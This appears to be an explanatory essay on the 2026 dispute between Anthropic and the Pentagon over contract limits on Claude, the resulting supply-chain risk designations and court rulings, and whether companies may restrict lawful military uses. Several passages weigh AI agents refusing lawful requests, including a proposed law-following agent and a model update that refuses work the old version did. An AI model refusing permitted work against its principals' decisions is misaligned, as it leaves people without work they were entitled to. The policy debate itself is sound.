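A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether a company may set limits on the use of its AI beyond those set by law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion, describes how it began. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept this language within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

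On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The military had used Claude within Maven days earlier, at the start of the war with Iran.

O'Keefe's proposal differed from both sides' positions. Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that may be lawful, since the Pentagon's own directive allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term formally excluded illegal orders, but the department's lawyers would usually decide what was lawful. A law-following agent would accept lawful work that Anthropic's contract ruled out, and might refuse work that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved.

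Anthropic challenged two supply-chain risk designations, made under different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

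On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling conflicts with the California decision and gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also says Hegseth denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

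On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending then, and the September ruling remained in force.

### Should companies be able to say no?

A company may know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. If Anthropic thinks Claude is likely to mistake civilians for soldiers, it has good reason not to sell Claude for autonomous weapons, even if the sale is legal. Company limits can also cover gaps in the law, such as those on mass surveillance, until legislators act. And if agents replace officials who might have refused an order, the supplier may be one of the few left who could refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit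 Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other suppliers that fear such punishment may agree to terms they consider dangerous.

The case for government control is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A supplier that sets its own limits on military operations makes public policy, possibly for commercial reasons. It might also tighten those limits during a war, or release a new version of its model that refuses work the old version did. If soldiers died because a model refused a lawful request, their families might be unable to hold the company accountable, especially if the contractor defense protected it.

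These arguments justify the Pentagon buying from another company. It had already signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, so Anthropic's refusal could not stop it from using AI. The arguments are weaker support for declaring a supplier a security risk, which also affects the supplier's business with other contractors. The Pentagon's worry about updates has some merit, but it applies to any company that can change its model remotely, including one that accepts every term. The department could deal with much of that risk by running a fixed version on its own computers and testing each update before installing it.

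Congress could settle the question by writing limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for those limits. Companies would still have to train models to recognise orders that violated them, and the Pentagon would have to accept that some of its own agents might refuse.
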